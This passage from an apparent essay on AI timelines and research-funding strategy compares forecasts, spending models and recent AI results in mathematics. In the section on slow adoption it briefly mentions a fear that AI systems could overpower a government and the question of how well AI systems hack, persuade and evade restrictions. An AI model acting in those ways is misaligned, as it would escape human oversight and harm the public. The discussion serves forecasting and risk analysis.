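Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they also call the explosion far from certain, because familiar bottlenecks, such as scarce computing power and slow training runs, could prevent it. Pachocki and Clark can see data from inside their companies, which gives the warning some weight, but those companies may also gain if people believe their products are about to become much more powerful. The paper does show that some people inside the laboratories are now concerned about an intelligence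 explosion too.

### Forecasters who expect it later

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed Kokotajlo in Patel's debate, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gives a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, because he thinks there is too little evidence that better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed stock of chips and data. This is the same dispute about λ, β and bottlenecks discussed earlier. He still expects AI to keep improving, with systems that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

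Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. The difference matters little for whether governments need a plan, because a 15 percent chance of an intelligence explosion would be reason enough. It matters more to someone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one, because the ten-year project would probably finish before any explosion if the chance is 15 percent, but probably not if it is 55 percent.

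The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later still. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, was 2047. The experts' two numbers together imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median is later than 2050.

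This result does not rule out dramatic change before mid-century. A panellist could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2035 and still think that some professions would hold out for another 15 years. The survey also predates METR's report, and the institute itself has said recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, falls in between. In late July, its users forecast a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, which has little to do with whether AI can do AI research.

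Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In a series of essays, he argues that much recent progress came from using far more computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason longer, and that companies cannot keep multiplying that spending for many more years. His prediction is useful because it directly conflicts with Kokotajlo's for the same year. Christiano said in Toronto that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years. If Ord is right, one year of AI research could still produce large gains, but the next year would produce smaller ones.

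Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, doubts the method rather than the budget. Like McCaleb and George, he thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But a language model doesn't need human-level intelligence in every respect to speed up AI research. If it can run experiments cheaply enough, it might help people find the method that LeCun thinks is missing. So his objection is a stronger argument against language models becoming superintelligent than against their starting a sharp transition.

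### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that laboratories may move fast but argue that the rest of the world will adopt AI more slowly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs to make good use of it. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people have further reasons to adopt AI slowly.

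Forecasters who date the transition by visible upheaval need to account for delays in societal change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes one expert on "the enormous inertia in the real world" that will delay complete societal change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a reader who uses AI at work every day and told him he wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he has argued for a year and a half that AI systems are less productive than they could be because they lack basic abilities to learn.

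Slow adoption is a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because only AI companies need to adopt AI for AI research. Anthropic's engineers already leave most of their coding to Claude. AI research could therefore change completely by 2030 while hospitals still use much the same methods as they do now.

Slow adoption would also delay the point of no return if people lose control by handing decisions over to AI. Christiano fears that a group of AI systems could instead overpower a government without anyone deciding to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone gives a system that much power, and think people can limit what it is able to do. Evidence about how well AI systems hack, persuade and evade restrictions might settle that disagreement, but evidence about office workers won't.

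### How earlier forecasts have done

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post from 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted had not appeared by 2025. He also expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, volunteered for Kokotajlo's project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge, but these errors are easy to check.

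The AI Futures Project's later forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes about three to five years later than in the previous model. |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. |
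| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier. |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably arrives in 2027. |

The December change led many people to conclude that the original forecast had failed. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already rejected the forecast in November 2025, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term. He may turn out to be right, but 2027 hasn't happened yet, and a forecaster's change of mind doesn't show that the original forecast was wrong.

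Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) later added a note explaining the difference. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 17 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 percent chance that AGI does not arrive that year, and the median is 2030. Forecasts also differed within the project, where FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

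The reasons for the April change show how sensitive the dates are to the forecaster's assumptions. Kokotajlo (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If an automated coder is ten doublings away, that alone brings it forward by 15 months. He had also decided, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. That removes about one and a half doublings, or six more months. The first change came from measurements, but the second was mostly a judgment that another expert could easily have made differently.

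Other forecasts with short timelines have not held up well so far. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this. AI has since become extremely good at mathematics, but METR found that people were still running Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. A great deal would have to happen in the next few months for the forecast to come true.

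Some of the more cautious forecasts look too slow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research extrapolated from a time horizon that doubled every 170 days, and concluded that AI was four years from completing month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several 2026 estimates suggest, the wait is less than three years. Greenblatt also expected a speed-up well below METR's central estimate.

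This record is too short to show that either camp is consistently right. It does show that careful forecasters can change their dates by several years within a few months, so nobody should build a budget around the latest forecast. Even Naam, who thinks the popular forecasts are badly misleading about ordinary work, says the forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

The end of 2027 will provide a better test, but not a decisive one. Suppose one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 55 percent chance of arriving by then and another gives 15 percent. If it doesn't arrive, the first had put 45 percent on that outcome and the second 85 percent, so someone who trusted them equally should now trust the second about 1.9 times as much. If it does arrive, that person should trust the first about 3.7 times as much. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz worries that people will treat a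 quiet 2027 as proof that there was never any danger. On these numbers, it would justify only a moderate loss of trust in the forecasters with the shortest timelines.

### Why one date is not enough

News coverage tends to report the early end of a forecast. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. This fairly describes what some experts think is possible, but a funder also needs to know how likely it is and what to expect if it doesn't happen.

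Many of the shortest forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI development. A funder might accept a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies press ahead, but also see a 40 percent chance that companies or governments slow development considerably. If a slowdown would reduce the chance of such a researcher arriving that year to 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 34 percent.

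Forecasters are often unsure of their own numbers. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, one commenter gave early 2031 as the median date for the full automation of AI research, with a one in four chance that it would happen by about mid-2028. On reflection, the commenter said that the comment didn't describe their views very accurately and that those views weren't very stable.

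Even a reliable median would leave out much of what a funder needs. Suppose two funders both have a median of the end of 2031 for the transition. The first is almost certain that it will come within a year of that date. The second thinks four outcomes are equally likely: it comes by the end of 2027, from 2028 through 2031, from 2032 through 2041, or after that or never.

By the first funder's forecast, a three-year project starting in January 2027 will almost certainly finish before the transition, and a ten-year project almost certainly won't. If the second funder's probabilities are spread evenly within each period, the three-year project has about a 62 percent chance of finishing before the transition, and the ten-year project about 38 percent. The second funder therefore has reason to worry about the three-year project, which the first considers safe, and might fund the ten-year project,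 which the first would reject.

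## What a deadline does to the value of research funded now

Suppose that in January 2027 a funder has to choose between two projects on the same problem. One takes two years and has a 5 percent chance of solving it. The other takes eight years and has a 20 percent chance. If they cost the same and there is no deadline, the eight-year project is clearly better. With a deadline, the funder also has to ask whether each project will finish in time:

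value of a project = chance of success × benefit × chance that it finishes before the transition

The formula counts late work as worthless, which is the most extreme version of the closing window.

A fast forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that the transition comes after the two-year project ends and a 10 percent chance that it comes after the eight-year project ends. A slow forecaster puts these chances at 90 and 60 percent. Both projects have the same benefit, so the table omits it and shows the chance that a solution arrives in time.

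| Forecast | Two-year project | Eight-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Slow | 4.5% | 12% |
| Even mix of the two | 3.5% | 7% |

The even mix favours the long project because choosing the short one loses seven and a half percentage points if the slow forecaster is right, while choosing the long one loses only half a point if the fast forecaster is right. A funder would have to be about 94 percent sure of the fast forecast before the short project became the better choice.

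This assumes that the two projects cost the same. With a team of the same size, an eight-year project would cost about four times as much as a two-year one, so the funder could run four two-year projects for the same money. The short project is then better value per dollar under both forecasts, provided there are more short projects as good as the first. Under the even mix, the long project is better value only if it costs less than twice as much as the short one.

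Lead time is also usually longer than the research. If a foundation takes six months to approve a two-year project, and an AI company takes a year to adopt the result, the lead time is three and a half years. A foundation can shorten the lead time without changing the science, by deciding faster and by involving the result's eventual users from the start.

A near deadline is a reason to spend sooner, but also to avoid slow research unless its results will still be useful after the transition.

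### Results that keep their value

Suppose a result that comes after the transition keeps a fraction k of its value. The last part of the formula becomes:

chance of finishing in time + k × chance of finishing late

On the fast forecast, and with equal costs, the eight-year project is worth more than the two-year one once k is a little over 0.03. If late results keep half their value, the long project is worth almost three times as much as the short one. The fast forecast therefore justifies rejecting the long project only if late results are nearly worthless. That may be true of a method for keeping AI under human control, but it is hard to believe of a map of human proteins.

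This helps address the tension in McCaleb and Chou's statement between a coming event horizon and long projects. On the fast forecast, a ten-year project has less than a 10 percent chance of finishing in time, so a funder who holds that forecast can justify the project only if late results, or partial results along the way, would be quite valuable.

McCaleb and Chou's position is easier to defend if they are very unsure of the date. The funder in the previous section who thought four periods equally likely gave a three-year project about a 62 percent chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project about 38 percent. For that funder, the ten-year project matches the three-year one if its payoff per dollar, should it finish in time, is about 1.6 times as large. Waiting until 2030 to start the ten-year project would cut its chance from 38 to 30 percent. The horizon is therefore a reason for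 McCaleb and Chou to start their long projects soon, but not a reason to prefer long projects, since it makes every one of them worth less.

### Spending now or saving

A foundation can also keep its money and look for better projects later, but the window may close first. If the window has a 30 percent chance of closing each year, it has only a 49 percent chance of still being open after two years. Waiting two years is therefore worthwhile only if money spent then, with the window still open, would do about twice as much good as money spent today. The table gives this multiple for other waiting times and annual risks.

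| Yearly chance that the window closes | Held 2 years | Held 5 years | Held 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 35 |

Investment returns help a little. At 8 percent a year, money grows by about 17 percent in two years, so with a 30 percent yearly risk the foundation would still have to spend each dollar about 1.75 times as well. It might manage that if it learned a lot in the meantime, or if AI systems made research much cheaper. The foundation can also spend the money on something else if the window closes. If that is worth half as much as spending it today, the figure of 2.0 in the table falls to 1.5.

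In 2026, some people in AI safety began urging individual donors to front-load their giving, which means giving most of it as soon as possible. Their advice is aimed at "unhobbled" donors, their term for people who can decide quickly, take risks and do without a tax deduction or a large institution's approval. They think a dollar given in 2026 buys things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because political positions on AI are still forming, new researchers need time to become useful, and new organisations need years to earn trust. Large sums are coming from OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's employees, but the advocates expect that money to arrive slowly and go mainly to existing organisations. A small donor who starts an organisation now could therefore decide what the large funders pay for later.

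Much of this would be true without an AI deadline. Suppose each doubling of the total money spent on a problem brings the same gain. If that total quadruples by 2028, an extra dollar in 2028 does a quarter as much good as one now, even if AGI is thirty years away.

Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* made an earlier and more cautious case for giving now. More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which had stopped funding several kinds of work. Todd, who had helped recommend grants in another funder's latest round, estimated that organisations doing such work faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high. That is about the same as the penalty for waiting two years under a 30 percent yearly risk. He thought other donors, such as McCaleb's Navigation Fund, would probably cover the most pressing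 gaps within a couple of years. But he also thought later opportunities might be better still if someone found an effective way to spend large amounts on alignment research.

Advocates of front-loading have a problem similar to Astera's, because several things they want to fund are slow. If money that comes in 2028 may be too late, an organisation that needs until 2029 to earn officials' trust may be too late as well. Their argument works best for projects with short lead times, or for donors who think the transition is probably at least five years away.

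They also claim that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This is plausible if the yearly risk is 30 percent, but at 5 percent, a foundation that waits five years breaks even if it spends its money 1.3 times as well, and it could easily learn enough in that time to do so. Mistakes made in a hurry may also grow, since a badly chosen early grant can attract much more money to a bad idea if large funders pick from whatever organisations exist.

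### Models of when to give

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers how the value of work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future depends on when people do it. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so early researchers may study the wrong danger or solve something that others would have solved anyway. But it is better to correct a field's direction, train its members and recruit new ones early, because the benefits last longer or grow. Some research also has to happen in stages, which is another reason to start early. Ord was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

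Ord did not build a formal model, but he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that efforts to grow or redirect the field had ten times as much. This assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended building up the field for a decade, which has now passed, and doing more of the direct research afterwards. If the transition is now only a few years away, researchers can see the problem more clearly and new recruits have less time to recruit others, so his reasoning favours direct research much more than it did in 2014.

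Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about the date. He compared work that helps if AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes 20 to 70 years from now. As in the example of quadrupled spending, he assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. His first model multiplies three ratios:

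value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

Relevance is how well today's work is aimed at the problem people will face. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these medians, extra work for an early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though an early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

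In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that adding 1 percent to the work done so far makes the total 1 percent larger at every later date. Preparing for a late arrival then has the advantage, by about half. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and tentatively concluded that the field should do more to prepare for an early arrival.

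The inputs hardly support even that. Each ratio rests on guesses from five to eight people. Multiplying the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153, so the first model could support almost any conclusion. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer. The reasoning about diminishing returns still holds, since it doesn't depend on the numbers.

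Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) uses a much more detailed model. In it, a single funder controls all the money for reducing risks from AI and decides each year how much to save, spend on research, and spend on influence over AI developers. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns. For example, doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The chance of success rises with research and influence along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder tries to maximize the chance that AGI goes well, averaged over all the years in which it might arrive.

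The best spending rates for 2022 to 2030 depended on the median date for AGI and on how hard the problem was. The table gives them as the percentage of the funder's money spent each year.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 to 6.5 |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3 percent a year and concluded that it should spend at least 5 percent. The deadline matters most when the problem is hard, because a funder with eight years can't wait, as one with decades could, until it has saved enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

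The gains from better timing are moderate. With a median date of 2030, the best schedule gave a chance of success 12 to 39 percent higher than steady spending of 4 percent a year did. With a median of 2050, the gain was 2 to 12 percent. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by changing plans when their forecast changes. A funder who went from near certainty of medium timelines to near certainty of short ones gained 40 percent by adopting the new best schedule. A funder whose forecast changed in the opposite direction gained 20 percent. On these inputs, keeping a slow plan when timelines are short is a worse mistake than keeping a fast plan when they are medium.

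Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is that it barely accounts for research other people pay for. They also assume that the funder can't delay AGI and that diminishing returns stay the same for decades. A user has to set about 40 numbers, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on his own estimates. The spending rates are best read as a sign that 3 percent was too low for someone who expected AGI around 2030.

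One of Cook and Corlouer's inputs was the $32.3 billion they thought was available to effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding. Of this, $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's, and he lost his fortune the next month when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. A funder who saves risks losing the money as well as running out of time to spend it usefully.

Their single funder also has no use for money once AGI exists, which makes saving look worse than it is. The donor model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives some value to leftover money. The best spending rate in that model still rose as timelines shortened, but it was lower than in an earlier version where leftover money was worthless.

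In reality there are many funders, and they disagree. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. Each has a fixed budget that earns a constant rate of interest, and each can see what the other spends. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one spends nothing until the other's money has run out. Even a slight difference in patience produces this split. The impatient funder has an advantage, because she can spend quickly knowing that the other will pay for the later years.

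Trammell's formula applies to a disagreement about deadlines if each funder's discount rate reflects how likely they think the window is to close each year. Suppose two funders start with equal budgets, and each doubling of yearly spending brings the same gain. The impatient funder discounts the future at 30 percent a year and the patient one at 2 percent. The patient funder then spends nothing for more than six years. At the start, the impatient funder would have estimated only about a 15 percent chance that the window would still be open by then. If it is still open, she should doubt her forecast, but she will have no money left to spend in response.

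A foundation therefore has good reason to look at what other funders are doing before it adopts the schedule that is best for the whole field. If most donors are rushing, one with a slower forecast may do more good by holding back. But Trammell's model has no deadline and lets the patient funder invest at a constant return indefinitely, so it can't show that anyone should wait through a possible AI transition. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for investing now and giving later, does not apply its argument to such risks, on the grounds that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing them changes over time.

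### Planning mainly for short deadlines

Some people argue that funders should plan as if the deadline were near, even if it probably isn't, because their work will matter most in that case. This argument depends on both the probability of a near deadline and how much a funder can change if there is one, often called leverage. Delaney says in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to probability than to leverage. If a near deadline has a 20 percent chance, preparing for it deserves priority only if an extra dollar does more than four times as much good in that case as it would otherwise.

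A near deadline might make research funded now more valuable. If AI safety research doubled in size every two years, people would do about a thousand times as much of it in the next twenty years as in the next two. Under Cotton-Barratt's first model, an extra hour of work would then be worth far more if only two years remained than if twenty did. Delaney adds that it is easier to prepare for AI that resembles today's systems. A shorter deadline may also be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce.

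Each of these points has a good reply. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* mainly argues that a longer wait lets people build up more resources before the critical period. This weakens the argument from neglect, because a researcher trained today can train others over the next twenty years, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. A more dangerous situation is also not necessarily easier to improve. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as work accumulates, and two years of work can't get anyone near the steep part, an extra grant will achieve almost nothing. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If no such plan exists, funding two-year research projects may have little leverage in the case that makes them seem most urgent.

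In most cases, Cook and Corlouer's model did not support saving for a late arrival of AGI when AGI was probably near. The exceptions mostly combined a low chance of near-term success with large gains that a funder could reach in a few decades. The opposite bet, spending heavily now although AGI was probably far off, made sense when research was a poor substitute for influence over AI companies and that influence faded quickly or soon became more expensive. Cook and Corlouer recommended further study of this second bet because nobody can make it later.

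Suppose the fast and slow forecasts are equally likely to be right, and the two projects cost the same. The two-year project is then a better choice than the eight-year one only if a success is worth 15 times as much in the fast case as in the slow one. That could be true, given the thousandfold difference in effort, but a funder who relies on it should be able to say what the two-year project would change.

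Ord (2026) returned to the question in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He says a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving sooner at about one in five. A book project therefore keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. Ord concedes that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next best.

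Ord thinks that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early transition, but that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects such as founding a field or training students. In an interview that Wiblin summarised, Ord agreed that work for short timelines has special advantages but still called for a balanced portfolio.

He published the essay in March, eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who now puts the chance of a transition within five years at 50 percent should expect the book to keep half its value, so they might still write it if it were more than twice as good as any quicker project. If they put the chance at 90 percent, the book would need to be ten times as good, which few books are.

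## Whether to leave hard problems to future AI systems

A slow project can also lose its value if AI solves the problem first. If AI systems will soon do research faster and more cheaply than people, a foundation might do better to keep its money now and buy AI labour later. This is an objection to the third premise of the argument for urgency, that markets, governments and future AI systems will not solve the hard problems in time.

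Suppose a human team starts on a problem in January 2027 and needs six years and $2 million. In January 2030, AI systems appear that can do the same work in six months for a tenth of the price. A foundation that waits for them gets its answer in mid-2030 for $200,000, two and a half years before the human team would have finished. It can spend the other $1.8 million on nine more problems of the same kind.

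Even finishing before AI may not be worth much. If the team needed only three years, it would finish in January 2030, and the $2 million would have bought the answer six months before AI could provide it. Six months is a long time for people dying of a disease that the answer could treat, but it hardly matters for most theorems.

Waiting for AI to make research cheaper can be the better choice even if the research might then come too late to be useful. At 8 percent interest, a dollar grows to $1.26 in three years. If research then costs a tenth as much, that buys 12.6 times as much of it. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that it becomes too late, the research has a 34 percent chance of still being useful after three years, so waiting buys 4.3 times as much useful research on average. Spending the dollar now would be better only if the yearly risk exceeded 57 percent.

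However, this calculation assumes that the arrival of AI researchers and the closing of the window are unrelated. If AI that can do research also brings the transition, the window may close within months of the fall in price, leaving the foundation little time to spend its savings. The calculation also assumes that twelve times as much research is twelve times as valuable, though somebody has to check and use it. And if research becomes that cheap, companies may do it without a grant, in which case the foundation should neither fund work on the problem now nor save for it.

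### What AI has done in mathematics

The objection's best evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts of new results from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing idea about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

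Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in this work come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one of them invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

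People have checked much less. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

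The model's reliability is also hard to judge. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. He has also asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

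Epoch AI's collection of Erdős problems is smaller but easier to interpret, because the failures are public too. Paul Erdős was a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, some trivial and some central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, out of 652 that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the official test, which gave each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the four other models solved none.

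Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, bringing its total to five of the 68 problems solved. This took more than $220,000 of computing power, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which may still be cheaper than a year of a mathematician's time. The successful attempts cost less than $6,000 in total, so nearly all the money went on failures. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the work harder than it needs to be, because writing one can be a huge project in itself. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines long in Lean.

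By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release. A mathematician who picked one of the 63 remaining problems at random on 1 September had about a one in five chance that someone else would solve it first within two months.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how far the distribution of the prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. Alpöge spent about six weeks on the proof with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered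 the work toward certain approaches, but says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and no human could check it by hand. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, spent the next day checking it by machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined carefully. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

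Most published theorems get a much less thorough check than this, so the claim that Claude helped prove the hypothesis is about as secure as it can be after two weeks. But nobody fully understands the proof yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

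Alpöge's proof also superseded another AI result. OpenAI's October release included a claimed proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The Riemann hypothesis implies this and much more, so that result was out of date in about six weeks.

For problems like these, the overtaking objection mostly succeeds. The answers are hard to find but quick to check, and finding them doesn't require waiting for experiments. AI companies also work on famous problems at their own expense, partly because they value the publicity. A foundation therefore has little reason to pay a human team to spend six years on a well-known conjecture if the only goal is to learn whether it is true.

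That does not mean a foundation should save the money for AI labour. OpenAI's model and the version of Claude that Alpöge used were both internal, so a foundation could not have paid to use either, however much it had saved. Companies may keep using their best models themselves before selling access, so a funder who waits for cheap AI researchers may get them only after the companies have picked the problems they like.

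A project that starts today can also use AI. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians who receive grants increasingly work with AI and can switch to a better model when one comes out. The foundation may still regret paying salaries before the better model arrived, but the project need not fall behind.

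### Research that only experts can judge

Most research can't be checked with a tool like Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

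Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Newer models may also do better. But the result fits METR's finding that AI sped up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. It suggests that an AI system can do most of the work in a project and still produce something experts don't accept. Mathematicians can tolerate a high failure rate because Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, but in a field where an expert has to read every paper, each failure takes up an expert's time.

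If an AI system wrote 722 papers in such a field and an expert needed a week to assess each one, one person would need about 14 years to assess them all. If only a tenth of the papers were good, the expert would spend more than 12 of those years on the bad ones. Even if AI labour cost almost nothing, the assessment would take nearly as long.

### Experiments that take their own time

In biology and neuroscience, much of the delay comes from the experiments. Cells take time to grow, and scientists studying how a mouse's brain changes as it learns have to wait for the mouse to learn. To measure a treatment's effects after five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years.

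Suppose that AI systems arrive in January 2030 that can instantly do all the thinking in a research project but cannot shorten the experiments. The table compares waiting until then to start a project with starting it in January 2027 and having the AI systems do any thinking that remains in 2030.

| Project | Answer if people start in 2027 | Answer if everyone waits until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem: six years of thinking | January 2030 | January 2030 |
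| Laboratory study: two years of design, two of experiments, two of analysis | January 2031 | January 2032 |
| Patient study: one year of planning, five of follow-up | January 2033 | January 2035 |

Starting early saves no time on the theorem, one year on the laboratory study and two years on the patient study. In each case, the time saved equals the experimental time people complete before AI arrives. The funder should therefore start the slow measurements soon and worry much less about who will analyse them.

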